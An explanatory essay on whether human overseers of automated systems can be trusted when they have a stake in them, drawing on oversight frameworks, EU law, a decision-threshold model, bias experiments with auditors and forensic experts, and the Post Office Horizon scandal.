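# Can human oversight of automated systems be relied on when the overseers have a stake in the system?

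## What human oversight requires, and what it means to have a stake

Human oversight of an automated system means people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers and companies rely on it where automated decisions can do serious harm, for example in welfare, policing, medicine, lending and hiring. The European Union requires it by law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The overseers may have chosen the system, built it, or come to depend on it for their income.

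In a hypothetical case, the manager of a city benefits office bought a system that scores claims for likely fraud and suspends payment on the highest-scoring claims. She argued for the purchase before the city council, and the savings she reported helped her get promoted. Eighteen months later, a caseworker shows her a batch of suspended claims in which most of the claimants had done nothing wrong. The manager has the authority to switch the system off and keep more people from going without money the city owes them, but she will then have to explain the purchase.

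### Oversight, intervention and stake

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as the deliberate monitoring of an automated system by people an organisation has assigned to watch for risks and intervene when they see one. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. An overseer can be a clerk who reviews single decisions, a company board or an outside auditor. A claimant who happens to notice a mistake and complains is not an overseer, because nobody gave her the task.

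Intervention means overriding an output, or pausing, changing or withdrawing the system. The consequences for the person who intervenes vary enormously. A caseworker who restores one payment loses a few minutes, while a manager who withdraws the system loses the savings and the contract, and undermines her own justification for buying it. Gaube and colleagues count economic cost and reputational harm among the factors that affect how feasible an intervention is, and they treat willingness as part of an overseer's capability.

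A stake is anything an overseer gains if the system stays in use or loses if it stops. Some of the examples below come from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions.

- Money: an outside auditor who hopes that the same client will hire it again has a reason to keep that client content.
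- Career: in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff worked under performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.
- Reputation: Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and some local managers discouraged or forbade advisers to override it because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.
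- Authorship: an engineer who chose the score at which the city suspends a payment, and who later reviews complaints about suspensions, is checking her own judgement.
- The organisation's aims: the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out.

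An invested overseer is one who has a stake in the system. The benefits manager has several stakes, none of them improper. Almost anyone who works for an organisation has some interest in its projects, and the person who chose or built a system often understands it better than anyone else there. Invested overseers don't necessarily act on their stake, and how often they do is an empirical question.

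### Two degrees of oversight

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, sorts overseers by their influence on a decision. First-degree overseers take part before the decision is final and can affect the result. Examples include a doctor who weighs a suggested diagnosis and a judge who reads a risk score before setting bail. Second-degree overseers review or audit a decision after it has been made, and they can reverse it. Oversight can also have several layers. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, hears appeals over posts that the company's moderators and software have taken down.

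Software developers are hard to classify. A developer who sets the score at which a system blocks a payment influences every later block, even if no human reviews any of them. Laux would therefore treat some developers as first-degree overseers, deciding case by case.

He then pairs each of the two roles with two ways of failing, lack of competence and false incentives. The table below shows his four combinations, with examples from the invented benefits office.

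| | Lack of competence | False incentives |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree oversight | A caseworker cannot tell a sound fraud score from a faulty one. | A caseworker's bonus grows with the number of suspended claims. |
| Second-degree oversight | An auditor lacks the statistical training to detect bias in the scores. | An auditor softens its findings so that the city will hire it again. |

A stake in the system falls under Laux's heading of false incentives, which also covers boredom, tiredness and lack of time. The table is useful because a remedy for the problems in one column may not help with those in the other. A statistics course will help an auditor who cannot detect bias, but it won't change the incentive of an auditor who wants another contract. Laux proposes six principles for building distrust into oversight institutions.

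The benefits manager belongs in both rows. She had no part in past suspensions, so she is a second-degree overseer towards those claimants. But if she leaves the system running with the same settings, her choice shapes every later suspension, much as a developer's choice of threshold would.

### The four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they derive four conditions, and an overseer is effective if and only if all four hold.

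- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does a right to object in an office that ignores objections as a matter of course.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
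- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to the other interests involved.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for what happens. An effective overseer is someone who has this responsibility and fitting intentions. The benefits manager knows about the wrongful suspensions, can end them, and is thinking clearly. If she keeps the system running to protect her record, she is fully responsible for the result, but her intentions make her an ineffective overseer.

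A stake can directly affect whether an overseer has fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues name conflicting interests as one reason an overseer might not make the effort to reduce a risk. Their example is a human resources manager who must guard against unfairness in a hiring system but must also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

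The condition is harder to apply than it looks, because it allows for competing considerations. A manager with fitting intentions may still keep a flawed system. The caseworkers it replaced may have made even more mistakes, or switching it off might delay payments to thousands of other claimants. An outsider who sees only that she kept the system cannot tell whether she weighed the claimants' interests properly or served her own.

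A stake can also damage the other conditions indirectly. According to Sterz and colleagues, motivation helps an overseer maintain epistemic access. A manager who would rather not know the error rate can avoid learning it by never commissioning a count. Someone else's stake can weaken an overseer's causal power. The Polish advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm, but their managers' fear of scrutiny made that authority much less useful. The link to self-control is the weakest, because Sterz and colleagues have in mind states such as exhaustion or intoxication, which a stake does not cause. The EDPS, however, restates this condition as agency, and observes that operators may hold back from an override because they fear the consequences if the machine later turns out to be right. Under this looser reading, a threat to someone's job can undermine the condition.

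Making overseers answerable for their actions does not reliably help. Sterz and colleagues point out that requiring a report after every override gives an overseer an incentive to be careful, but also an incentive not to override. Their framework is conceptual, and they say that the links between particular pressures and particular conditions still need considerable empirical research. The framework gives a reason to expect that a stake will weaken oversight, but it does not measure how much.

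### Missing an error and not wanting to find it

Oversight can fail just as badly when the overseers have no apparent stake in the system. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists had no evident reason to want the system to be right, but when its suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

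Psychologists treat automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also list motivation, organisational factors, workload, training and screen design as causes. Inattention and having a stake are therefore not entirely separate problems. An employer with a stake in speed can set targets that reward quick acceptance of outputs, and its clerks will then check too little even though they gain nothing personally from the system.

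Inattention and self-interest in an overseer look the same from outside. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure could reflect a good system, inattentive officers, or officers who did not want to be held responsible for overriding it. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a court could establish automation bias from a single decision, because doing so takes many data points and knowledge of what the right answer would have been. Proving that a stake swayed an overseer would be similarly difficult. The difference shows mostly when someone points out the error to the overseer. An inattentive caseworker then has no reason to leave it uncorrected, whereas the benefits manager has already seen the wrongful suspensions and still has reasons to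 do nothing.

The broadest review of oversight rules, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), deals almost entirely with overseers who cannot find errors. It covers 41 documents from around the world. Of these, 23 are passed or proposed laws, and the rest are official guidance or papers about two contested kinds of risk-scoring tool in the United States. Green uses "human oversight" narrowly to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm gives a specific prediction or decision, which is close to Laux's first degree. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

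Green first finds that the evidence does not support these policies, since most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies assign to them. Rules against solely automated decisions are easy to satisfy with a person who approves everything. Officials who do have discretion often use it badly. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate, and judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. But staff who screened child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed.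 Green's evidence justifies not assuming that oversight works, though it does not show that oversight always fails.

Green also finds that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift blame for harm from the people who chose the algorithms to the people who operate them. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the vendors blamed the operators, and the police chief, who had put the system's error rate at 96%, blamed sloppy investigative work. A junior employee assigned to check a system can therefore protect a leader or vendor with a large stake in it from blame. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm publicly and win approval for it before they adopt it.

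He also summarises the requirements in the seven documents on "meaningful" oversight. The overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the output, but none of these requirements concerns what the overseer stands to gain.

### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has consented. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rule, but the wording sets almost no standard for the human involved. European data protection authorities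 have added in guidance that the involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to overrule the machine.

The EU's Court of Justice tightened the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the judgment, a decision can still count as automated if it rests decisively on the machine's earlier result, even if a human had real power to decide otherwise. The test covers decisions by an official who approves everything, because it depends on how far the score determined the outcome, regardless of why the official agreed with it.

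The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, goes further for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be in a position to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
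- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26(2) also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final text of the EU AI Act with their four conditions and found that it reflects causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They write that the fourth, fitting intentions, has "little direct equivalent in the legal text", which regulates actions rather than motives, although they expect the Act's heavy fines to encourage compliance. An official who bought a system and owes her promotion to it can still meet every requirement in Articles 14 and 26(2).

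Article 14 does not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

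## How a stake changes what an overseer decides and what an overseer sees

A stake can distort an overseer's judgment in two ways. She may know that a system should stop but keep it running because she would lose too much by stopping it. Or she may sincerely believe that the system is sound because her position affects how she reads the evidence. Changing her pay or job security could alter her decision in the first case, but it might do little to correct her mistaken belief in the second.

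### A rule for stopping

Suppose a system may have a serious fault. Let p be the probability that it has one, H the harm it will do if it is faulty and keeps running, and C the cost of stopping it. If stopping the system prevents the harm, then stopping is right when the expected harm is greater than the cost:

pH > C

An overseer who thinks only of herself weighs smaller sums. She bears a share h of the harm, perhaps through a lost bonus or a damaged career, and a share c of the cost of stopping. She may also pay a personal penalty r for raising the alarm, for instance if her colleagues stop trusting her. She therefore stops the system only when:

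phH > cC + r

In a hypothetical case, a fault would do $100 million of harm and stopping the system would cost $5 million, so stopping is right whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. The manager in charge would bear 0.1% of the harm, or $100,000, and 1% of the cost of stopping, or $50,000. Raising the alarm would cost her another $30,000. Since stopping the system would cost her $80,000 in total, she comes out ahead by stopping it only if the chance of a fault is above 80%, so she waits until then.

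At a 50% chance of a fault, the expected harm is $50 million, ten times the cost of stopping the system. But the manager faces a certain loss of $80,000 if she stops it and an expected loss of only $50,000 if she doesn't, so she may leave it on even if she reads the evidence perfectly.

Dividing both sides of her rule by hH shows where the 80% comes from:

p > (c/h)(C/H) + r/(hH)

Her share of the cost of stopping is ten times her share of the harm, so c/h is 10. That alone raises her threshold from 5% to 50%, and the penalty for raising the alarm adds another 30 points. Protecting her from retaliation would therefore remove less than half of the distortion. The table applies the same formula to other hypothetical overseers of this system.

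| Overseer | Share of harm (h) | Share of stopping cost (c) | Penalty for the alarm (r) | Stops when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager in the example | 0.1% | 1% | $30,000 | 80% |
| The same manager, safe from retaliation | 0.1% | 1% | none | 50% |
| A partner with equal shares | 1% | 1% | $30,000 | 8% |
| A partner with larger equal shares | 10% | 10% | $30,000 | 5.3% |
| An official who takes the blame for harm but loses little if the system stops | 1% | 0.1% | none | 0.5% |
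| An inspector on a fixed salary with no shares | 0 | 0 | $30,000 | never |

The formula leaves out conscience. It describes someone with none of the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. An overseer who had them would apply pH > C whatever her own position. Even a little concern for other people changes the result a great deal. If the manager values each dollar of the total harm and the total cost at one cent, on top of her own losses, her threshold falls from 80% to about 12%. The example shows which way a stake shifts a decision, but it can't predict what a real manager would do.

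### The case for overseers with a stake

Some stakes improve oversight. A pilot who would die in a crash has a stronger reason to heed a warning light than a supervisor on the ground who would lose a bonus. In the formula, an overseer's threshold is exactly right if she bears equal shares of the harm and the cost, whatever their size, and faces no penalty for speaking up. If there is a penalty, it matters less when her stake is larger, so the partner with 10% shares comes closer to the right threshold than the partner with 1% shares. The inspector with no shares never acts except out of duty or conscience, because he would be penalized for speaking up and gain nothing from it.

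Some professionals do bear part of the harm themselves. *Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2017) uses the employment histories of nearly 1,500 bankers who arranged large corporate loans between 1994 and 2014. Bankers were more likely to leave their bank after one of their borrowers defaulted, went bankrupt or had its rating downgraded. A banker who expects this has a reason to choose borrowers carefully.

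But the timing of the loss matters. A banker who suffers when the borrower defaults has a reason to deal with a weak loan early, while one who suffers when the bank first records the loan as bad has a reason to delay recording it. An employer that punishes people for the faults they report raises r, even if it meant to raise h.

The other argument for invested overseers is that they know more. The person who built or bought a system has often seen it fail in small ways that nobody reported. Suppose a company runs ten systems with the costs above, and one of them has a 40% chance of a serious fault while the other nine have none. An outsider who cannot tell them apart puts the chance at 4% for each, which is below the 5% threshold, so the outsider stops none of them. An insider who knows which system is suspect can stop that one, at a cost of $5 million, and prevent an expected $40 million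 of harm. But this knowledge helps only if the insider is willing to act on it. The manager with the 80% threshold would leave all ten running even with the same knowledge, because a 40% chance is below that threshold.

This is a serious argument against removing everyone with a stake from oversight, since a neutral overseer who doesn't know the system can do as badly as an insider who knows it but has the wrong incentives. It may also be a reason to have insiders report what they know and let someone else decide.

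A stake can also make an overseer intervene too much. The official in the table would stop the system at a 1% chance of a fault, even though the expected harm is $1 million and stopping costs $5 million. This is sensible from her point of view, because the public will blame her for an accident but not for the loss of service. A consultant who earns fees for repairing systems has a similar reason to find faults in them. In the benefits office, a caseworker who feared blame for every fraudulent claim might want the software to suspend more payments.

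All of these calculations take p as given. But overseers have to estimate it from complaints, error counts and test results that are open to interpretation, and a stake may affect their estimate. If it does, an overseer with perfectly balanced incentives can still leave a dangerous system on because she sincerely thinks it is safe.

### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for choosing it. The idea goes back to the organisational psychologist Barry Staw's experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business school students role-played a company's investment decision. Staw varied whether a student was personally responsible for an earlier investment, and whether that investment had turned out well or badly. Students committed the most money to the earlier choice when they had made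 it themselves and it had gone wrong.

If the effect is real, it applies closely to the benefits manager, who argued for the purchase that led to the wrongful suspensions. Staw's experiment suggests that she might respond to the complaints by paying for an upgrade, while a newcomer would cancel the contract. But the students in the experiment handled imaginary money in a single session, and their careers didn't depend on the outcome.

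Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) tested 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that failed replication and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their analysis in advance, partly supported the original finding. These results are too weak to justify assuming that anyone who chose a failing system will put more money into it.

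Responsibility may also be the wrong explanation. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) describes two experiments that compared people who had chosen a course of action with people who had not. Those who had chosen it liked it better, and people who liked it better invested more in it and stuck with it for longer. Once the researchers took this preference into account, responsibility made no further difference. People who had not chosen the course of action but favoured it persisted as much as those who had chosen it.

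A common remedy is to have someone who did not approve a project review it. On Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' account, that works only if the reviewer does not favor the project. If the benefits manager left and the city replaced her with her deputy, who supported the software just as keenly, the change would achieve very little.

In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested whether it helps to separate the first decision on a project from later responsibility for it. They ran the test in a working organisation, because most earlier research had used students, and found conditional support for the separation. Making decision makers answerable for their choices looks less promising. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt in 2021 to reproduce an influential finding that accountability helps. The researchers first followed the original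 procedure as closely as they could, then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability.

In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2011) found no bias in what people searched for after receiving bad news about their own earlier decisions. This result is contrary to a widely cited 1987 study and to the common suspicion that invested people avoid looking for bad news. However, the participants could look up information easily, and no one could later use it against them. A manager who orders a count of errors creates a document that her superiors may read, so she has a reason to avoid ordering one that the participants did not have.

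People can also be slow to give up something they have worked for, even when the alternative is plainly better. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people earn a lottery ticket by doing a real task, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. Most people switched, but 23% kept the ticket they had earned. The better ticket was obvious in this experiment, and an overseer rarely has such a clear comparison.

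### Bank managers and bad loans

Staw later looked for the effect outside the laboratory. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed banks over time and concluded that they became more willing to recognise and write off bad loans after their senior managers left. That is what we would expect if responsibility for past lending keeps executives committed to it. A bank that admits a borrower may not repay has to record a loss, so the executives who built up the lending have a reason to wait.

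The study has the advantage of covering real executives and real money, but it can't show what the executives believed. The departing managers may have sincerely thought the borrowers would recover, or they may have known the loans were bad and hidden it. Their successors had an incentive to write off loans early, because a new manager who does so can blame the losses on her predecessor and start from a lower base. In the terms of the stopping rule, the newcomer's r is close to zero or even negative. The departures also weren't random, since a board that has lost patience with bad lending may replace the managers and order the write-offs at the same time.

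Most of these explanations support the same practical lesson for oversight, because new managers exposed the losses whether the old ones had been mistaken or evasive. The new managers' figures weren't necessarily accurate, though, since a successor who benefits from a clean start may write off loans that would have recovered.

### Auditors and advisers who believe their own figures

To distinguish what people believe from what they find convenient to say, researchers have to ask for their honest opinion when they are rewarded for giving it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) did this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, after a first experiment with professional auditors.

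The auditors were 139 employees of one of the four largest American accounting firms, with an average of five years in the job. Each read five short descriptions of companies whose bookkeeping the rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying in. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The first group also valued the company's items somewhat more favourably, though that difference was not statistically significant.

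The gap of eight percentage points is modest, but its cause was also slight. No client existed, nobody's fee depended on the answer, and the auditors did not have to defend their opinions to anyone. The participants were also unusually wary. Their firm had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. However, the researchers had picked cases near the edge of what the rules allow, and the gap might have been smaller in clearer cases.

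The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. The agents advised their own side on the price, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million.

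Sellers' agents privately valued the asset for sale at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, though both groups had read the same documents. Nobody on their own side would learn what they wrote, and exaggerating could only lose them money, so the simplest explanation is that they had come to believe the figures that suited their side.

The agents knew their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment of the same kind, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the expert figure, and only 25% were right.

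The way the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations, although Moore and colleagues had expected it to. Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more when their side got a better price, and some hoped their principal would reward them with further business. In the third experiment, it also made no significant difference whether agents had never met their principals or had spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. Taking a side seemed to be enough to bias the agents' valuations.

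These experiments are much better evidence that a role can bias people without money than that money has no effect. Each had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The sums were also tiny, and a $9 fee is a much smaller stake than that of an auditor who gets half of her income from her largest client.

A rough calculation suggests how such a bias would affect when an overseer stops the system. The buyers' agents valued the company about 30% below the professors' figure. If an overseer with perfectly balanced incentives underestimated the chance of a fault by the same proportion, she would stop the system when the true chance was about 7% instead of 5%, which is a fairly small error. But with the same bias, the manager with the 80% threshold would never stop the system, because her estimate could not rise above 70% even if a fault were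 certain. A mild misjudgement can therefore make decisions much worse when an overseer's incentives are already poor, though people may not misjudge faults to the same degree as company values.

One theory is that conflicts of interest compromise respected professionals gradually. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how compromised they are. If the theory is right, asking an overseer whether her stake has influenced her will not reveal much.

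### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

The most direct test with experienced professionals comes from the courts. In several American states, a court can detain a sex offender after his prison sentence if experts consider him dangerous enough. The experts often use standard scoring instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised rates a person from 0 to 40 on traits such as callousness, and the Static-99R estimates the risk of another sexual offence from a short list of facts such as age.

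Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the procedure. The experts received free training on the two scoring instruments. Three weeks later, each had a 15-minute meeting with a retired lawyer, who played a prosecutor to half and a defence lawyer to the other half. They then scored up to four files at $100 a file. Only four experts guessed that the case was a pretence.

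On the three main files, experts for the prosecution gave psychopathy scores about three points higher on average than experts for the defence. The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large effect. The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, since a trial could involve any of them. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The same pattern was weaker on the Static-99R, probably because it leaves less to the scorer's judgement.

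Since the researchers chose who worked for which side, the difference can't have come from lawyers picking sympathetic experts. The experts also had no long relationship with the lawyers to protect. Murrie and colleagues argue that experts in real cases face more pressure to favor their side, because they may work with a lawyer for months and they choose which people to interview and which records to request.

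Individual scores varied widely around the averages. According to a forensic psychologist's blog (March 2013), prosecution experts gave one file scores from about 12 to 35, and defence experts gave it scores from about 17 to 34. Many experts on opposite sides therefore agreed, and some defence experts unexpectedly gave higher scores than some prosecution experts. The researchers looked for traits that would identify the experts susceptible to bias, but found none, and experience made no difference. When they asked the experts who was most at risk of bias, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named veterans.

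The experiment also had no experts working for a neutral party, so it can't show which side moved away from the right score. A study of real cases helps a little. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) had two independent raters rescore 44 offenders whom the state's expert and the defence's expert had both scored. The independent raters' agreement with each other was almost perfect, at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Their agreement with the state's experts was only 0.29, and with the defence's experts 0.14.

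The agreement between the independent raters shows that the checklist need not produce such large disagreements. But two people who use the same method on the same files can agree and still be wrong. The independent raters gave higher scores than the experts on either side, which does not prove that both sides were wrong, because the raters worked from files alone, while the original experts could also have interviewed the offenders.

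In practice, lawyers choose their experts, so field studies have trouble separating the effect of being hired by one side from the effect of being the kind of person that side likes to hire. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes this objection to most of the earlier research. A survey of 109 practising evaluators by Caroline Chevalier and colleagues, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, found that how evaluators reported and interpreted scores varied with the side that usually hired them. Either effect could explain this. Both are a problem for anyone who relies on an overseer, because a company that selects its own reviewer can pick someone who already thinks well of the system, and the role may then push her further in the same direction.

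### How far the findings reach

In a German experiment, Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess the credibility of witnesses, and showed them all the same summary of a child abuse case. They told each participant that one of three parties had commissioned the assessment: the defence, a lawyer for the alleged victim, or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the witness than those working for the alleged victim's side.

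An overseer might similarly reach a fair overall verdict but write a report that stresses the reassuring evidence. Anyone who reads only the report would get a more favorable impression than the verdict justifies. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for at least 206 participants but could not find enough qualified people, so the experiment may have missed a small effect on the ratings. They also had half of the participants compare rival explanations in a grid, a technique that intelligence analysts use to counter bias, but this made no significant difference to either measure.

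The other research they review is just as mixed. One group of researchers produced the bias with only a letter from the hiring party, and could not remove it by asking people to consider evidence on both sides. Another group sent similar letters and produced no bias. A further study found the bias mainly in cases where the evidence did not point firmly to one conclusion.

That pattern matters for oversight because early warnings are usually ambiguous. A handful of complaints about a benefits system might mean a serious fault or ordinary mistakes. Once thousands of claimants have proved that the city wrongly cut off their money, even a committed supporter of the software will struggle to call it sound, but by then most of the harm has happened.

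Some of these findings apply to professionals better than others. Staw's effect is uncertain even among the students he studied, while the bias towards one's own side has appeared in working auditors and experienced forensic experts, so professional training evidently does not remove it. Professionals also face opposing pressures that were absent from the experiments. An auditor can lose her licence for approving false accounts and lose a client for rejecting them. Only field research, such as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid environmental auditors, can show which pressure is stronger.

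None of these experiments asked people to oversee an automated system. The forensic scoring comes closest. Experts applied a standard instrument to a fixed file, yet their scores still tended to favour their own side. An overseer who decides whether a fraud score was reasonable has at least as much room for judgement. She may also be subject to automation bias, whatever her stake.

### Why disclosure does not solve the problem

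An easy response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. The overseer keeps her role and her stake, and the people who rely on her can take the stake into account. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars that they could see only from a distance. Advisers who could inspect the jars more closely gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this arrangement.

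Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were further from the truth than when the conflict was not disclosed.

Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a research summary, offers explanations for both halves of the result. Advisers may feel free to give biased advice once they have warned the listener. Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, even when they know they should. They would also need to know the size of the bias to correct for it, and the agents in the valuation experiments could not judge the size of their own bias.

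The coin experiment differed from a working relationship in that the adviser and the estimator were strangers with no future together, and the estimator could not get a second opinion. A company's auditor has a reputation to lose, and an experienced client may be better at discounting a conflicted adviser's advice. In his doctoral dissertation, Cain suggests which organisational settings might ease the problems of disclosure and which might make them worse. The experiment also did not test other uses of disclosure, such as letting people refuse a conflicted adviser altogether.

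Professionals may not be good judges of conflict-of-interest rules. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a team that included Loewenstein found that doctors' judgements of such rules were biased in their own favour, and that financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias. The research began after Loewenstein and his colleagues heard objections to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest policy and wondered whether the same objections would sound ridiculous if the policy concerned another field.

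In the benefits office, disclosure would mean telling the city council that the manager who reports on the software also recommended it. The council would then have good reason to distrust the error rate she reports, but it could not work out the true rate without asking someone else to check a sample of the suspended claims.

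## The record in public bodies: benefits, prosecutions, courts and a missile warning

The auditors and forensic experts in those experiments spent a few minutes or hours on their task, and nobody was imprisoned because of what they wrote. Public bodies have overseen automated systems for years, and those systems have affected real defendants and benefit claimants. Some failed so badly that judges, auditors and public inquiries obtained the overseers' own papers, which record what the overseers had heard about the faults and what they did next.

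### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, relies on postmasters to run most of its local branches. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a supplier that later became part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every transaction at a branch and calculated how much cash and stock should be there. If postmasters counted less, the Post Office made them pay the difference from their own money or future income. The Court of Appeal, in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), noted that Horizon gave postmasters no way to dispute a figure. They could only ring a helpline, and the Post Office continued to treat the sum as a debt.

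Bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software sometimes created shortfalls when no money was missing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates in its first volume that British courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters, and many repaid losses that had never occurred. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, could not establish the cause of those deaths but does not rule out a connection.

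Police forces and public prosecutors handle most suspected thefts in England and Wales, but the Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own postmasters. As a prosecutor, it had a legal duty to follow reasonable lines of inquiry and to give defendants any material that might help them. It had also bought Horizon and put it in every branch, and it collected the shortfalls as a creditor. If it had found the system unreliable, it would have lost its evidence in court, its claim to the money and its standing with the postmasters.

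Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. By April 2001, Royal Mail engineers had visited a branch that reported phantom sales and seen the phantom transactions themselves, but Fujitsu still attributed them to operator error. In 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* reported on the problems, and two members of parliament passed on similar complaints from constituents.

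In August 2010 Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote an internal response to critics of Horizon. He concluded that the system was robust, and cited the record of successful prosecutions as support. This was circular, because prosecutors had relied on Horizon's figures to win those cases. Ismay also considered whether to commission an independent review, but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and that "any perception that POL [Post Office Limited] doubts its own systems" would halt every prosecution and raise questions about people already in prison. The Post Office did not commission a review for another two years.

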